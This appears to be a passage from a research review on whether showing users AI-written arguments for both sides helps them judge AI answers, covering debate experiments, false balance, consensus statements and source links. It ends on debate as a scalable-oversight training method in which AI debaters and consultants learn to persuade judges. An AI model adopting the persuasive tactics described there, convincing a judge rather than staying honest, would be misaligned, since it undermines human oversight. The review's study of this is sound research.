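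The experiment is also a weaker test of bias than it appears. Before getting any help, sceptics were right almost as often as mainstream judges, so their general views on COVID-19 can't have had much effect on their accuracy. Someone who distrusts vaccines may have no opinion on how long droplets stay in the air. A stronger test would use claims that most of the sceptics got wrong because of their scepticism.

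Consultants were wrong about half the time, but the paper reports results separately for right and wrong ones, so we can estimate how accurate judges would be with a better adviser. Judges ended up right in 183 of 218 sessions with a consultant who was right (84%), and in 86 of 230 sessions with one who was wrong (37%). If they responded the same way to an adviser who was right about 70% of the time, they would be as accurate as they were after debates, and more accurate if the adviser was right more often than that. The same calculation for the debates about short stories gave a threshold of 86%.

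### Unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions, such as mirror life, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. They analysed responses from 507 people in five conditions, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, one matching each general statement. The first said that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The second said that the US funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea as unworkable.

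Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides and had to stay consistent with the general statement behind each. One debater therefore cited Concorde, which was carrying passengers by 1976. The other insisted that nobody had built such an aircraft for commercial use, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A reader who had heard of Concorde could tell which debater was wrong.

People's general beliefs mattered more here than in the COVID-19 experiment. About two thirds of the time, these beliefs matched people's answers to the specific question.

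Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. But the debate condition had only 92 people, and the 95% range for their final accuracy is about 47% to 67%, so they were not clearly better than chance. They also started 10 points below the people who had a consultant, which left them more room to improve. Guessing again at random would have raised their accuracy to about 50%.

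But random guessing doesn't explain the result. Of the people who changed their answer, 19 went from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong, a net gain of 15 right answers. If everyone had been equally likely to switch, 23 switches would have produced a net gain of about 4.

In two other conditions, people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Average accuracy among the 324 people in these conditions and the first group rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The 95% range for the final figure is about 53% to 64%, which is above chance. The best estimate of the gain is therefore about 10 points, not 16. The gap between debate and consultancy is still uncertain, because only 80 people had a consultant.

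Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. After a debate on one question about a technology, 89 people answered a different question about the same technology, and 58.4% were right. That was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether people learned something general or only which statement to choose.

### Who changed their minds?

If people took only what they already believed from the two sides, those who started out wrong would stay wrong. The published percentages make it possible to check this in both experiments:

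| | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 debates, mainstream judges | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19 debates, sceptical judges | 46% | 17% |
| COVID-19 consultancies, all judges | 46% | 31% |
| Technology debates, correct general belief | 38% | 12% |
| Technology debates, mistaken general belief | 33% | 28% |
| Technology consultancies, everyone | 41% | 44% |

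(The technology debates include all 324 people.)

Between a third and a half of the people who started out wrong changed to the right answer after a debate. People with sceptical or mistaken general beliefs did so about as often as the others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people take from a debate only what they already believe.

General beliefs may have had some effect on people who started with the right answer. In the technology debates, 28% of those with a mistaken general belief gave up the right answer, compared with 12% of the others. The mistaken belief could explain this difference, but the 28% represents only 11 of 40 people.

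The table also shows that debates corrected no more mistakes than consultancies did. Debate's advantage came from far fewer people giving up right answers, which makes sense because a judge in a debate always hears someone argue for the right answer.

However, adding an opponent seems to have made judges in the COVID-19 experiment less willing to accept a correction when the adviser was right. Consultants who were right corrected 75% of the judges' mistakes, while debates corrected only 45%.

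After COVID-19 debates, judges were less likely to correct a wrong answer the more confident they had been in it. They corrected 62% of their low-confidence errors, 50% of their moderate-confidence errors and 33% of their high-confidence errors. With consultants, judges corrected slightly more of their high-confidence errors (42%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Biased reading would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove bias. People may have been more confident about claims that sounded especially plausible, which would also be the hardest to refute. Similarly, judges who started out right were right after a debate 85% of the time, compared with 45% for those who started out wrong. That gap may be due partly to bias, partly to real knowledge, and partly to some claims being harder than others at every stage.

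Neither experiment had a group that answered twice without seeing any arguments. Such a group would show how many people change their answer just because someone asks them again, or because they have had 11 minutes to think. It would also give a better estimate of the benefit of debate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 10 points, but part of that gap arose because consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled people. If judges with no help had stayed at 63%, the benefit of debate would have been about 7 points.

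A group that saw no arguments still wouldn't settle how much bias there was, because everyone had to commit to an answer before reading. Committing may have made some people defend their choice, and someone who asks a chatbot a question without answering it first might be more open to either side. To test this, researchers would need to compare people who answer first with people who go straight to the arguments.

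### Voting and discussion

If people are biased in different ways, combining their judgments might cancel out some of the errors. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. They formed the groups after collecting the data and used the answers people had given before any discussion.

The groups' accuracy by majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant. The confidence-weighted vote after the debate was the most accurate method in the study, but it was right for only two more of the 72 groups than the plain majority vote.

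Voting by itself can make accuracy better or worse. If three people are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each person has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time, close to what the groups achieved. But if each person has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time, because most members usually choose the wrong answer. Voting therefore helped only because most people were already right after the debate. It would not correct a mistake that most people share, such as a common misconception about a disease.

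People who discussed the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes became more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%, while their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. When people talked with two AI models instead, their confidence rose by a similar amount, and their accuracy gain of about 3 points was not statistically significant.

People who were confident after reading a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a combined sample, 61% of debate readers were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Among people who had heard only a consultant, average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, but accuracy did not improve. So a company that uses its users' confidence to decide which answers to check again would do better if those users had heard both sides.

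### Researching an answer the AI has already given

The belief that gets in the way can be a new one, such as an answer the AI has just given. Recchia and colleagues investigated this in a second study, in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants gave their own probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using a chatbot. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

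Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident still after doing their own research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. It also rose in the second wave of the study, when participants earned an extra $15 for every right answer.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any part of the explanation. This could have happened on one of the Lojban questions, where participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained the opening words first, then compared the verbs. Anyone who looked up the opening words would have found that GPT-4 had translated them correctly. But both options began with the same words, so checking them couldn't help participants tell which option was right.

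Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. One suggestion for the Lojban question was to check the opening words. The lists didn't help, as people who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

This study suggests that access to outside evidence is not enough to undo the influence of a verdict people have already seen. It doesn't show how people read two opposing arguments, because nobody received a case against GPT-4's answer. In the researchers' first study, people who had read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer than people who hadn't. None of these experiments tested whether it is better to show both sides before or after the verdict.

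It is also hard to say how much of the extra confidence was unjustified. Some wrong answers may have had so much apparent support online that a careful, unbiased reader would also have become more confident. Researchers could test this by giving some people the same web pages without telling them what the AI had said.

The closest to such a group were 10 people who researched the questions without the AI's help. They were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answers without the research questions. If people had made their mistakes independently, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points over 48 questions, so the 4-point figure suggests that many people in that group were following the same answers.

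Two of the 10 people who had not seen GPT-4's answer scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 who had. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of the 106. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing the AI's answer may have lowered the scores of the best researchers and raised those of the worst.

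## Can showing both sides make a settled question look open?

Presenting both arguments can mislead even open-minded readers, because the layout suggests that the evidence is fairly even. False balance means presenting two sides equally when their evidence is very unequal. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a guide to biased reporting, gives the example of a comment that it's OK to conclude Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, but also OK for others to keep questioning it.

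Experiments on news coverage show that balanced reports can make people think experts are more divided than they are. Nobody seems to have run the same test with arguments written by an AI, but there are reasons to expect a similar effect.

### Why equal space looks like equal evidence

In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), the psychologist David Rapp says news reports often set one climate scientist against one denier, as if opinion were split 50-50. By comparison, he says, if 99 doctors said you needed surgery and one disagreed, you would probably listen to the 99.

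This is misleading. If 97% of experts agree on something and you pick two at random, the chance of getting one from each side is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about 6%. If experts are evenly split, the chance is 50%. So if the two had been picked at random, hearing one from each side would be strong evidence of an even split. But a journalist who always quotes one from each side will produce the same pair whatever experts think, so the pair is not evidence of how experts are split. Readers have to remember this and discount the apparent balance.

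Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, suggests that people often fail to do so. He also offers two other explanations that fit his results. Seeing two positions may lead people to divide opinion into two camps and move towards giving the two equal weight. Or the conflict may make people feel less sure of everything, including how many experts are on each side.

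### Evidence from the news

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to it, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that the warming was entirely natural. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, and Boykoff and Boykoff considered these articles the closest to what scientists were saying. So the problem was giving the two views equal weight, since an article could mention both and still be accurate.

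Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested how balanced coverage affects readers. They randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of article: claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only the claims for it, only the claims against it, or something unrelated. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided statistically accounted for the link between balanced coverage and lower certainty, which fits the explanation above.

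Those readers had no other information about what experts thought. Koehler made the test harder by giving everyone the actual numbers. In his second study, each of 393 people saw one economic statement and the percentage of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
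| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some people also saw one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments and showed the percentages on the same screen. The comments still made people perceive clearly less agreement on the first two statements, and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the last two, where the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

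The dissenting comment about taxis was barely a dissent, since its author added, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

Koehler found a smaller effect with film reviews. People who saw the counts of good and bad reviews estimated critics' overall score for well-reviewed films at about 89 or 90 out of 100. Adding one excerpt from the best review and one from the worst lowered the estimate by 2 to 5 points. The effect was largest in the version that made people rate each excerpt first. A person checking an AI's answer would presumably read the arguments at least that closely.

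Not every experiment has found the same effect. Koehler describes an earlier experiment where reading opposing articles made people more uncertain about one scientific controversy and less about another. His own studies also measured what participants thought the experts believed, which is different from what participants came to believe themselves.

### Can a consensus statement repair the damage?

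A consensus statement tells the reader what most experts think or where the evidence points. (Researchers on journalism usually call it a "weight-of-evidence statement", which has nothing to do with the measure used in the house-price experiment.)

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2022, *When Fairness Is Flawed*) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agreed, even when a mainstream view accompanied it, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But when people read a consensus statement afterwards, this effect disappeared, and their belief in climate change and in the scientific consensus rose.

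This can be true even though the comments in Koehler's study had an effect alongside percentages, which were a very precise consensus statement. He compared people who saw the percentages and the comments with people who saw only the percentages. A consensus statement can more than make up for the harm done by a contrarian argument and still work less well than it would alone. If so, showing both arguments with a consensus statement would leave people better informed than showing only the arguments, but less sure of a settled point than showing only the statement.

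Other studies also suggest that telling readers what experts think can partly correct the impression that a settled question is open. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that telling readers how experts were distributed across competing claims reduced some of the uncertainty that conflicting coverage can create. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports that people who saw a consensus message estimated scientific agreement on vaccines at 90% on average, compared with 84% for people who didn't, and were less inclined to believe in a link with autism. The difference in estimates is small partly because people who didn't see the message already gave a high estimate.

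The format of a consensus statement may matter. According to Rode (2021), one study found that plain text or a pie chart worked best for communicating the climate consensus. Another used a drawing of ten scientists, nine in green and one in red, and found a fairly weak effect. Landrum and Slater discuss the objection that citing a percentage of scientists makes science sound like a vote. An AI could avoid this by also giving the evidence behind the agreement, such as large studies that found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

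The larger difficulty is that experts haven't been surveyed on most questions people ask an AI, such as how many moons Neptune has. If the AI writes the consensus statement without a source, the statement could be as wrong as anything else it writes, and more persuasive.

### What changes when an AI writes both sides

A journalist who wants a dissenting expert has to find one, and for some claims there isn't one. A language model can write the dissenting argument anyway. When Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue that Neptune does not have more than 13 moons, it did, though it would be hard to find an astronomer who agrees.

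The two arguments also look alike. A newspaper might quote a professor of climatology on one side and a lobbyist on the other, but a model writes both arguments in the same confident style and at about the same length. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that this fluency gives a powerful impression of professional authority, which makes weak reasons harder to notice. A label such as "The AI wrote this argument on request" might help less than hoped, because Koehler's participants also knew how he had selected the comments.

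In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both sides rejected more of ChatGPT's right answers, which is consistent with false balance. But the lack of a verdict could also explain this, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought the question was open.

The debates about COVID-19 claims are evidence against this concern, since they made judges more accurate even though the false side got equal time. One likely reason is that the judges were often wrong at first, so hearing the case for the truth could help them a lot. Someone who already knows that vaccines don't cause autism would benefit little from a balanced display and might become less confident.

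Accuracy scores can also fail to show the damage. Suppose a parent correctly believes that a vaccine is safe, and a balanced display lowers their confidence from 95% to 70%. They still give the right answer, so their accuracy is unchanged, but their Brier score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.09, and they might well put off the vaccination.

### Do chatbots do this without being asked?

A chatbot could also create false balance in an ordinary answer, especially if the user seems to want it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this with 135,000 responses from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). The questions covered climate change, vaccines and evolution, and the user's tone ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical.

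None of the models gave false balance in response to sceptical users. On climate change, Llama used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical as when the user was neutral. Qwen's use of such language rose less and its tone softened, while Mistral's answers hardly changed. The exception was vaccines, where Llama rebutted myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. Cheon mostly counted types of phrases, so the results don't show what impression a reader would get. Much larger models might also behave differently.

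*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) told models to answer yes or no and give a brief explanation. For most combinations of topic and model, they gave a balanced answer instead in 0% of cases, and the highest rate was 11%. The clearest exceptions were abortion and LGBT rights, where values play a large part. Because the prompt asked for a yes or no, these rates probably understate how often the models would give both sides in a normal conversation.

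*Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how chatbots handle conspiracy theories, found more varied responses. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 of the questions. Versions of Grok-2 stood out for very different strategies, and the audit describes answers that sympathised with the user's suspicions and pointed to sources with conspiracist views. Such answers can make a theory look respectable even when they also debunk it.

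The models in these tests mostly took a side on settled questions, so the risk that a two-sided display will make such a question look open comes mainly from the instruction to argue for both answers.

### Other remedies

If readers see the AI's verdict, they at least know that it doesn't rate the two sides as equal. But this may not be enough. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, seeing both sides seemed to make people doubt right answers even when the verdict was shown, though that could be chance. The verdict can also be wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), Americans discussed political headlines with chatbots that labelled the headlines true or false. This generally moved people's trust in the right direction, but their trust also changed when the chatbot was wrong. A probability would also distinguish a settled question from a close call, which a verdict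 alone doesn't.

**Giving space in proportion to the evidence.** *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments on a similar approach, with 887 people, nearly all students. Participants read about a made-up disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion with either three advocates of the vaccine and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier.

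The discussion made people less willing to be vaccinated, and the researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the denier helped. About 80% of participants in the second and third experiments recalled how many advocates took part, so most had noticed the imbalance. But both versions contained the same amount of argument. An AI display would more likely give the stronger side more text or more arguments, which the researchers didn't test. Longer text could also persuade people for the wrong reason, as it seems to have done slightly in the single-turn debates.

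**Warning people about false balance.** Schmid and colleagues also had some participants read a general explanation of false balance before the discussion, without being told whether the discussion would be an example. This warning reduced the damage to people's intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine in both experiments that included it, and the damage to their general attitude in one. The effects were small, but a warning is easy to add, since the same text could go above every display. One risk, which nobody tested, is that people would also use the warning to dismiss the weaker-looking side of a question that is still open, or a correct objection to a wrong AI answer.

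One remedy is to let the model decline to argue a side, as Freedman and colleagues did by allowing their models to reply "N/A" instead of inventing an argument. Readers might learn as much from the blank as Si and colleagues' participants did from two texts that agreed. But a confidently wrong model may decline to argue for the truth, leaving the user with a one-sided explanation supporting the wrong answer. Declining to argue one side also differs from Gemini's stock refusals, which left the user with nothing. I know of no experiment that tests this remedy with users.

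A display could flag any statement that the retrieved sources don't support, such as the invented ranking for Joe Torre, or use base scores to mark weak arguments. Flags would help less with arguments that draw a wrong conclusion from true statements, like the one about proposed missions to Neptune. A reply explaining the mistake would address both problems. In Schmid and colleagues' experiments, an advocate's rebuttal of the denier's claims reduced the damage more than the warning did. But some damage can remain. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites research in which false statements swayed people even after a fact-check.

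Of these remedies, consensus statements, warnings and rebuttals have the best evidence, but it comes from experiments with news articles and mock television. None of the experiments tested them alongside a pair of AI-written arguments.

### When the question really is open

Leaving out one side can mislead people just as badly. An AI that argued only that a higher minimum wage costs jobs would hide that about as many economists on the panel disagreed as agreed. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), when people disliked AI answers to political questions, their common reasons included both one-sidedness and false balance. Some also complained that answers misrepresented opposing views, which could easily happen when a model has to argue for a side it would normally reject.

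Even researchers who study false balance have had trouble telling settled questions from open ones. Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 articles on what to do about global warming, and found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to different approaches, from voluntary and cautious to mandatory and urgent. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection seems right, because scientists can say how much warming to expect, but how much people should pay to prevent it also depends on what they value.

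It therefore helps to sort individual claims instead of whole topics. Economists largely agree that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, but that doesn't settle whether a country should have one. A display could treat the claims differently:

| Type of claim | Example | What to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evidence has settled it | Vaccines cause autism | The verdict and a sourced consensus statement, then the opposing argument with a rebuttal |
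| The evidence could settle it but hasn't | A higher minimum wage costs jobs | Both sides, and how divided the experts are |
| It depends on values | A country should tax carbon | The agreed facts, then the case for each side with no verdict |

A claim depends at least partly on values if two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about it. If they couldn't, surveys, systematic reviews or official assessments can show whether the people who have studied the evidence have reached the same conclusion. The number of arguments a model can write for each side is very little help in classifying a claim, because a model can write some for almost anything.

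Someone has to decide which questions are settled, and in practice that would often be the AI. A model that is wrong about a claim may also be wrong about how settled it is. It would then confidently give the wrong answer and label the true one a fringe view, when the user most needs to hear the other side. Outside sources can reduce this risk. If there are none, as with a question about an unusual clause in someone's lease, it is probably safest to show both arguments and say that they may not be equally strong.

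## Do arguments help more than the sources behind them?

When outside sources exist, a display could show them and leave out the arguments. If an AI has retrieved a page that ranks baseball managers by wins, the user can look up Joe Torre there. Arguments about his ranking are worth reading only if they save the user time or help them catch errors they would miss with the page alone.

In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, when ChatGPT was right, people who read the Wikipedia passages were 6 points more accurate than people who read ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were 2 points less accurate. On those figures, the arguments would be the better choice only if ChatGPT were wrong more than three quarters of the time. Other experiments have compared sources with a one-sided explanation.

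### Links and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta and were not told that it was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links to web pages, some with both, and some with neither.

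| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Minutes per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 1.0 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.1 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 1.3 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 1.4 |

Compared with the bare answer, explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. The discernment measure used for the earlier experiments is therefore negative for the bare answer (−0.33) and the explanation (−0.17), but it is slightly positive with links (0.15).

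Even with links and no explanation, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. Part of that gap may exist because careful people click more. People who clicked still usually got these questions wrong, perhaps because each link led to a whole web page and they had to find the relevant sentence themselves.

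Adding links to an explanation helped people accept slightly more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Adding an explanation to links led people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Another listed skin as having a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

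A contradiction like this works as an unplanned counter-argument. Someone arguing against "yes" would have quoted the same two population figures, and the reader can compare them with the conclusion without looking anything up. In ChatGPT's failed refutation about Neptune's moons, the same kind of contradiction exposed a bad objection rather than a bad answer.

It also has an advantage over an objection written on request. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so this cue cast no doubt on them. A display that always includes an opposing argument objects to right answers too. (With only 12 explanations, the true rate of contradictions in right ones could still be as high as about 20%.)

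But users can't rely on contradictions to expose wrong answers. Nine of the 12 wrong explanations were consistent, and newer models probably contradict themselves less often. The result also depends on just three questions, which may have differed from the others in some other way. People accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came with no explanation, so the contradictions mostly cancelled out the persuasive effect of an explanation.

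Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions. Reading a highlighted sentence takes much less time than reading a second argument. The software would raise some false alarms, but the reader could often check them immediately.

### Evidence on the same screen

People seem much more willing to read evidence when they don't have to leave the page. *Show me the evidence* gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was. The AI was wrong about four of the claims. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, a second got an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third got neither. Everyone could open two short documents on the same screen with one click each.

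This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened neither. The share who opened both every time was 83% among those who got no explanation and 55% to 57% among those who got one, so some readers apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

One claim was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The AI called it true, with 73% certainty. One of the documents, written by a company that sells plastic-free tea bags, included the words "Yes, but not all tea bags." Anyone who read that far had a good reason to reject the AI's verdict, even without an argument against it.

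Participants had to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong:

| | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% |

When people had the evidence, adding an explanation made no significant difference to how well they used the AI.

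Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show whether they caused the low overreliance. Participants could also choose "do more research" without penalty, which makes the 36% hard to compare with overreliance in other studies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is a thesis that reprints the study, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it adds that people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% when they hadn't. That is only a correlation, since people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

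In the pilot, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true. After three sessions, they saw that people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. They changed the question and added a five-minute limit, partly to make people pay attention to the AI. Three people are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect if arguments add little to short, relevant evidence.

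### Time against accuracy

Reading sources usually takes longer, and *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extra time helps. In the study, 162 people checked details, such as which technology a study had used, that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs picked by a keyword search, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

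| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the explanation caught significantly fewer errors. Someone checking 100 of these answers with the paragraphs instead of the explanation would take about 13 minutes longer and catch 12 more errors, but would also reject 10 more right answers. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, the person would spend the same extra time to catch 2 more errors and would reject 13 more right answers.

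The discernment measure is between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, so the explanation seems to have made people less cautious without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also increased their trust in the AI that extracted the answers, even though they trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

The break-even accuracy offers a way to compare sources with a second argument. Below it, people are more accurate with the alternative than with a one-sided explanation:

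| Study | Alternative to the one-sided explanation | Break-even AI accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Si and colleagues | Both arguments | 60% |
| Palod and colleagues | Both arguments | 64% |
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | 70% |
| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs | 74% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links | 75% |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 82% |

All four figures for sources are higher than both figures for a second argument. The margins of error are wide, though, and most comparisons are across different tasks. The article task also favoured sources, because an answer counted as right if it matched the article, so the article always contained what people needed. Still, the results suggest that sources would remain worth showing at a somewhat higher level of AI accuracy than a second argument would. But an AI with 95% accuracy would exceed every figure in the table.

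### Where sources fall short

**The search can miss passages needed to check a claim.** Even when Si and colleagues retrieved ten paragraphs per claim, a necessary sentence was often missing. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the search terms included the AI's answer. One wrong answer was that researchers had used drones with thermal cameras, when they had used motion-activated cameras. A search for drones in that article would find little, and a reader could take the lack of matches as a sign that the answer was wrong.

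But the result looks much the same when the AI is right and the search has missed the relevant paragraph. This may be why people given the paragraphs rejected 16% of right answers, compared with 9% for people given the full article. The gap in acceptance was clearest for lists and summaries, such as a list of all the threats to an animal, where the evidence may be spread over more than three paragraphs.

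**People may not check the sources.** *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users. Most said they checked AI answers at least sometimes, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources. In interviews, though, people described checking sources as an effort. Such surveys probably overstate how often people check, since so few clicked on links in the experiment with Theta.

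**A source can reassure people without supporting the answer.** *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns that citations may lead doctors to rely on advice whether or not the cited text supports it. The study didn't test advice without citations, so it can't show how much of the reliance the citations caused. The paper proposes a better test that pairs right and wrong advice with sources that support it, contradict it or merely cover the same topic.

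**Some answers depend on reasoning that no passage contains.** No web page evaluates the integral that Palod and colleagues' AI solved, so a user who can't do the calculation needs someone to go through the steps. A web page might give the populations of Brazil and South America but leave the reader to divide one by the other.

Arguments and sources are therefore good at catching different mistakes. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people questioned ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT got the board size wrong in a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. One participant accepted the answer at first and found the mistake only by checking sources. An opposing argument from the same model might well have repeated the wrong size. But a one-sentence objection would explain that proposed missions to Neptune don't count as visits, which a source listing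 those missions wouldn't.

### The missing combination

This suggests showing people a case for and a case against the AI's answer, each built around quotations that software has checked against the source. No experiment seems to have tested whether this helps users more than the same quotations alone. Si and colleagues combined passages with a one-sided explanation, but not with arguments for both sides. Parrish and colleagues compared quotations with and without arguments, but people had written those arguments, and later experiments with AI debates did not include this comparison. Irons and colleagues list presenting a case for and against as future work.

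Most of the benefit may come from the quotations rather than the arguments. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which measures how well an AI's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, reports that improving those justifications requires adding outside information suited to the subject. A second argument that uses only information the model already has would not add any.

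A fair test would show every group the same quotations. One group would see only the quotations, another would see them in a one-sided explanation, and a third would see them sorted into arguments for and against the AI's answer. The test should include both answers with false facts and answers with bad inferences, because the arguments might help people catch only one kind of error.

The test would also have to be larger than most of the experiments so far. If people caught 81% of errors with quotations alone, as they did with the three paragraphs, reliably detecting an improvement to 86% would take about 860 judgments of wrong answers in each group. At four or five wrong answers per person, each group would need about 190 people, compared with 54 in the study by Irons and colleagues. The number would be somewhat higher than 190 because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

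## Can two-sided argument supervise AI systems that know more than their judges?

Most of the experiments so far asked whether a second side helps someone judge a particular answer. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, by rewarding them for winning. For training, a correct judgment on any one question matters less than honest arguments winning more often over thousands of questions. Their proposal is a form of scalable oversight, which seeks ways for a weaker judge to supervise an AI that knows more or can do more.

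### Same display, different training

A debate without replies looks the same to the judge as speeches from two separate consultants, but the developer rewards debaters and consultants for different behaviour during training. A consultant learns to convince a judge who hears nobody else, so confident repetition may be enough. A debater has to seem more convincing than an opponent, and repetition looks weak next to a relevant quotation.

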